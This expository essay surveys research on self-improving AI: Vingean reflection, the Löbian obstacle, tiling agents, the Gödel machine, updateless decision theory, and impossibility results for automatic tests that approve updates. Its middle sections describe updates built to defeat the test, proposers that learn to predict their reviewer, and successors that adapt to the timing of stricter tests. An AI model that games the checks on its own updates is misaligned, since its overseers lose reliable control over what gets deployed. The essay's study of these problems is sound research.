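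A recent result suggests that stronger agents are sometimes easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred how likely a model thought something was and used this to predict its decisions. Weak models' decisions followed their beliefs only loosely, while strong models came closer to a fixed rule, such as acting whenever the probability is above a certain level. An observer could therefore predict strong models' decisions more accurately, even in kinds of decision she had not seen before. But she first had to know what the model believed. A stronger agent may know things that she doesn't and couldn't work out, in which case even a perfectly regular decision rule won't be enough for her to predict what it will do.

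## Approving a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

Someone watching a stronger agent can wait to see whether a forecast about it was right, but its builder has to decide whether to switch it on before it has done anything. An agent about to rewrite its own program is in the same position as the builder.

The programmers of Deep Blue approved a player whose moves against Kasparov they could not foresee. They knew how it searched through possible games, and Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that this gave them good reason to believe it would play to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a successor or future self, without predicting its exact actions. A chess player does it on a small scale when she decides to think for another minute. She doesn't know what she will think of, but she expects the extra thought to improve her move.

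The usual model of a rational agent leaves out this kind of reasoning, according to MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a 2015 paper on Vingean reflection by Fallenstein and Soares. AIXI, for example, works out its own best action at every later step. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* notes that, by Vinge's principle, an agent can't do this for a successor smarter than itself. Engineers might use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they could not check an AI general this way, because it would have to run a whole war and invent strategies they had not thought of.

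### Talking about actions only in general

A designer can still prove things about whatever the successor might do. In Arbital's version of the rule, a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "in every situation" and "whatever action it takes". The designer doesn't try to prove that the successor will turn left in situation 17. She proves that if it takes any action *a* in any situation *s*, it has first proved that *a* is safe:

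$$\forall s, a:\quad \text{the successor takes } a \text{ in } s \;\to\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(s,a)$$

The symbol □ again means "has a proof". The designer can read the successor's program and establish that every action the successor takes has a proof, provided the program blocks every action that lacks one.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent designed around such a check. The agent has a fallback, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

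Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They use it because a successor's program is a mathematical object and because they expect a self-improving AI to seek very high confidence in some properties of its new code.

Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, whose fallback is at least as good as its own. It would like to reason as follows:

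1. In every situation, the successor either uses its fallback or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
2. If it uses the fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If it has a proof that its action is at least as good, the action is at least as good.
4. The successor therefore never does worse than its fallback, so replacing the current agent is safe.

A human designer would use the same argument to justify building the first agent.

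### The Löbian obstacle

The third step moves from "has a proof" to "is true", so the agent must prove that whatever the successor's system proves is true. If both use the same system, Löb's theorem is an obstacle, because a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P*" only when it can also prove *P* itself. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof of a statement only if it could have proved the statement itself, which makes the trust unnecessary.

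Taking the missing trust as an axiom would be far worse than lacking it, because the agent's proof system would become inconsistent. Let *P* be the statement "every possible action is at least as good as the fallback". The axiom implies that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true, so by Löb's theorem the system proves *P*, and the agent will approve anything. The system also proves 0 = 1 in the same way. Without the axiom, the agent can't use an argument that relies on this trust, even to approve a successor that differs from it only in having a faster search.

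Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They were studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that limiting an agent's computing power doesn't necessarily remove the obstacle.

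### A chain of weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. Let *T*₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later system *T*ₙ₊₁ consist of *T*ₙ plus an axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can complete the third step for a successor that uses *T*₆. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀, and the argument no longer justifies another rewrite.

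Even *T*₀ is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, so the weaker systems are not much of a handicap. The problem is that the chain ends. An agent that started with system number 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would reach *T*₀ in less than twelve days.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show that too much trust is also dangerous. An agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice again. Its fallback is to press. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it is safe to wait.

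The agent therefore waits. Its next self runs the same program and faces the same choice, so it waits too, and nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory, without the extra axiom, can't complete this argument. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough, since Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an early system that did this had almost the same problem.

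A comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent's argument is invalid because it passes responsibility along a chain with no last member. In a finite universe, some agent would eventually press the button. If there are only three steps, for example, the third agent can't leave the task to anyone, so it presses, and the first two are right to rely on it. The chain of weaker systems has the same effect. If the first agent uses *T*₇, the agents can put off pressing seven times, but the eighth uses *T*₀ and can't trust a successor, so it presses.

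This reply is right about the error, but it solves the problem only for agents with a known last step, which an agent meant to run indefinitely lacks. A penalty for delay would also give the agent a reason to press the button. If each step of waiting lost 1% of the value, pressing at once would be worth 1 and waiting at most 0.99. But the penalty would not help an agent that had adopted the trust axiom, since its system would still be inconsistent and could therefore prove that waiting was better.

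### What each escape gives up

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that any statement of a limited kind is true if the next system proves it. These statements claim that something checkable holds at every time, such as "at every step *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by step *t*". If such a statement is false, a finite amount of checking will show it. Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can rewrite itself any number of times.

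"Somebody will press the button eventually" is not a statement of this kind, because no finite wait could refute it. The agent therefore can't use the argument that led to endless procrastination, but it also can't trust its successor's proof that the successor will finish a task with no deadline. It can still trust a proof that the successor will press the button by step 1,000.

Rewards over an infinite future also fit the restriction if later rewards count less. Suppose the first step has weight 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, with every reward between 0 and 1. After ten steps, all later rewards can add at most 1/1,024. To prove that one plan is at least as good as another, the agent can show that after every step, the first plan's total so far plus the most that later rewards could add is at least the second plan's total so far. Each comparison involves only finitely many steps.

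Another way out is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the problem as much easier under this restriction. The original agent keeps control of its actions and has to trust only the successor's conclusions. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that the machine cannot rewrite some parts of its program. The paper calls the problem much harder if the successor must also be free to act, which is usually the reason for building one.

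#### Changing the logic

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* traces the obstacle to four properties of the agent. It can form sentences that refer to their own believability. If it believes *A* and believes that *A* implies *B*, it also believes *B*. It believes every theorem of its logic, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Together these properties yield Löb's theorem for belief, which leads to a contradiction if the logic also requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent.

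The paper argues that any humanlike reasoner can form the self-referential sentences, and the rules about theorems and consequences belong to every standard logic of this type. The natural assumption to drop is therefore that the agent knows its own beliefs. Dropping it is strange for an agent that has to reason about itself, because the agent may then believe something without being able to conclude that it does. Another option is to keep Löb's theorem and stop assuming that whatever an agent knows is true. The paper considers this possible but says it would need a robust philosophical defence.

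#### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design for a machine that uses proofs to improve itself. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine faces the Löbian obstacle because it can't verify the consistency of a new machine that uses the same proof system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, because carrying on means still using a proof system that it can't prove consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the machine can't rule out that its later self will accept a faulty proof and happen to make the best possible rewrite. It therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than waiting. Requiring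 such a proof protects the machine from bad rewrites, but may also block most of the good ones.

### Why no test accepts exactly the improvements

The designer might replace proofs with another automatic test, such as a reward model, a set of software tests or an AI reviewer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a test that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update could accept every improvement and nothing else.

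For their simplest theorem, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. Let the current program be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Given any test, one can build a proposed update as follows:

1. The new program contains a copy of the test and, by the trick that lets a program print itself, a description of itself.
2. It runs the test on the proposal to replace the current program with itself.
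3. If the test accepts, the new program outputs 0. If the test rejects, it outputs 1.

If the test accepts this update, the score doesn't rise, and if it rejects the update, it rejects an improvement. The machine with two lamps raised the same problem, with a forecast in place of the test.

A search that only has to find one improvement, rather than judge every proposal, can still fail. Suppose one program on the list of proposals outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if the search does not, while every other item is a copy of the current program. If the search picks the unusual program, that program is no better than the current one, and otherwise the search has missed the only improvement.

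Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins, always finishes, and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every proposal. A computer could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. Accepting whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would be a perfect test without randomness, and no such test exists. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to build the program that defeats it, but the program still exists. Moser and colleagues also formalized their main theorems and checked the proofs by computer.

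#### What the construction does not show

The program that defeats the test runs the test to the end and is useful only if the test rejects it. A developer, or an AI trying to get a bad update accepted, has no reason to write a program like that. An ordinary successor's behaviour doesn't depend on the verdict, so this construction gives no reason to expect the test to give the wrong verdict on it. Another test could also give the right verdict on this program.

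Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests for restricted kinds of program. The theorems don't establish how often a test will fail. They become more relevant when the system that proposes updates learns to predict its reviewer, since it can then tailor its proposals to the verdict. Even then, a cautious designer can reject anything she isn't sure about, but she gives up the guarantee that she will accept every improvement.

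If its proof system is sound, the Gödel machine never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues prove that it misses infinitely many good ones. Proving that an update raises the score from 0 to 1 may require proving that the current program will run forever, so no program can list every true improvement. A program can list every improvement that a given system can prove. If that list left out only finitely many true improvements, a programmer could add them by hand, and the program would then list every true improvement, which is impossible.

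#### Tests with a time limit

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what they measure. Suppose a program gets credit only if it finishes within *T* steps, and the list of proposals has a fixed length. The test can run each proposal for *T* steps and accept one that scores higher than the current program under the time limit. If "improvement" means a higher score under that limit, the test never misses an improvement on the list.

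The program that reverses the verdict fails here because it needs more than *T* steps to run the test. With more time it would finish and output 1, so the test has rejected a program with a higher true score. The guarantee holds only for the limited score.

The gap between the two scores can also grow over many updates. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each update makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

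| Updates accepted | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Score under the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test accepts every update, yet the true score falls by half. None of these programs refers to the test or involves deception, so the table is a better warning about ordinary successors than the program that reverses the test's verdict. However, Moser and colleagues chose the series to make the two scores diverge, and they don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

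A designer can detect this decline by occasionally testing with a longer time limit, so that losing slow successes lowers the score. But if the proposing system learns when the longer tests take place, it may adapt to them. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall in that case.

### From proof to probability

Abram Demski worked on tiling for years, but in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on the problem, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thinks maximizing expected value is a better model of an agent than proving every action safe, and he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a separate proof for each action.

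In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A design tiles if every earlier stage of the agent trusts the later ones.

Many decision rules fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that is sure to pay expects 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, and an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself to ensure it pays on heads.

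Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. It picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so the agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

#### The tiling theorem

Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It has no reason to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does, not on how it is built. But this proves little about trust, because the agent has already chosen everything its later self will do.

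Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, so it can do badly when the payoff depends on its choices in combination. Suppose it must choose between a green button and a red one twice, and remembers the rules but not its earlier choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixed pair pays nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green. It may therefore press red both times, and would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't face this kind of problem.

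It also assumes that each self-modification fixes only one other response and can't set off further modifications. The proof then has four steps:

1. Modifying oneself to take some later action is worth the same as acting normally now and taking that later action anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best normal action now combined with the best later action.
3. The agent expects its later self's choice to be worth at least as much as the best later action.
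4. The agent knows that its later self follows the same decision rule, so it can leave the later choice alone and expect at least as much.

If *u* is the agent's utility, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{any self-modifying action}] \;\leq\; \max_{a\ \text{normal}} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

The agent relies on a general fact about how its later self chooses, as Vingean reflection requires. It doesn't need to know which action that self will choose.

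The third step is the weak point because the agent must estimate the value of the best action as accurately as if it had already found that action, which in effect requires logical omniscience. Demski and colleagues compare this step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

An agent that can make mistakes may have good reason to reject this assumption. Suppose it estimates that one of two later actions is worth 6 and the other 4, but thinks there is a 30% chance that its later self will pick the worse one by mistake. It expects 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 if it leaves the choice open, and 6 if it modifies itself now to fix the better action, so it prefers to modify itself.

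The theorem also covers only stability. An agent that puts off pressing its button forever may never want to change its program either, so tiling doesn't show that a design is good.

#### Tiling without omniscience

An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the third step with a weaker one. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, then self-modification can look at most ε better than staying unchanged. If the agent faces the same finite set of choices many times and learns what they are worth, its average error over time shrinks to zero under further conditions.

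This is a real improvement, but a good average guarantees little about any single decision. An agent that errs in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes only seven errors in its first million rounds. Its average error approaches zero, but it never stops making errors, and it might make one when it considers an irreversible change to itself. The proof also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is independent of its choice in another. According to the paper, an agent can do without this assumption if it accepts a suboptimal result or explores, but exploring has its own dangers.

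#### When one logical inductor should trust another

Logical inductors, the markets that price mathematical sentences, are the natural setting for a tiling theorem without omniscience. Their self-trust theorem already lets an agent rely on its own later prices without knowing them. For a successor with a different design, the agent would need a similar property for the successor's prices *Q*:

$$P\big(\varphi \mid Q(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

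A track record could support such trust. Suppose the successor has priced 1,000 sentences at about 80 cents, and 800 of them turned out to be true. If the original market still priced similar sentences at 50 cents when traders could see the successor's price of 80, they would push the market's price towards 80. But the record covers only questions that have already been settled, and the successor may do worse on new kinds of question.

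Demski and colleagues describe several problems with building an updateless agent from a logical inductor. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost arbitrary, so the agent might commit to nonsense. They would like the agent to use the results of its calculations unless it has a good reason to ignore them.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the coin toss, in which the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. They want the agent to treat its own calculations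 the same way, but they don't yet have a good definition of what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

A logical inductor also has no price for statements about its complete state of belief, because a sentence listing all its current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that handles such long sentences. Demski also credits him with a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and thinks this area has the clearest open problems.

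### Checking results instead of reasoning

Engineers who build self-improving AI systems mostly avoid these questions. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that recent systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with measured performance. STOP, which rewrites the code that directs a language model, accepts changes based solely on external benchmarks. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, also depends on benchmarks.

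Testing a successor's results doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. It is also more reliable than asking a system to judge its own changes. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models' self-criticism stops helping after a few rounds, and that revising without outside feedback often makes their answers worse.

But rare failures are hard to find by testing. A successor that fails once in a thousand tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests without a single failure. If a designer then used it for a million similar tasks, she should expect about 1,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the later tasks resemble the tests, which is least likely when the successor is more capable and people give it new kinds of work. The designer also sees the results only after the successor has acted. This matters little if she can restore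 the old version, but a lot if the successor can do something irreversible.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests studying AI whose learning algorithm has a level the AI can't change, so that the AI never has to approve a complete replacement for itself. Demski replies that if we don't understand the algorithm that training produces, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own preferences about self-improvement. A fixed level therefore helps only if the designers can show that nothing inside the system can bypass it.

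A designer who can't prove that a successor will make good decisions may still be able to prove that it can't change the program that tests it or act before the test has finished. Proofs may be most useful for this narrower task. The designer can then judge the successor's decisions by their results, starting with tasks where she can undo a mistake.
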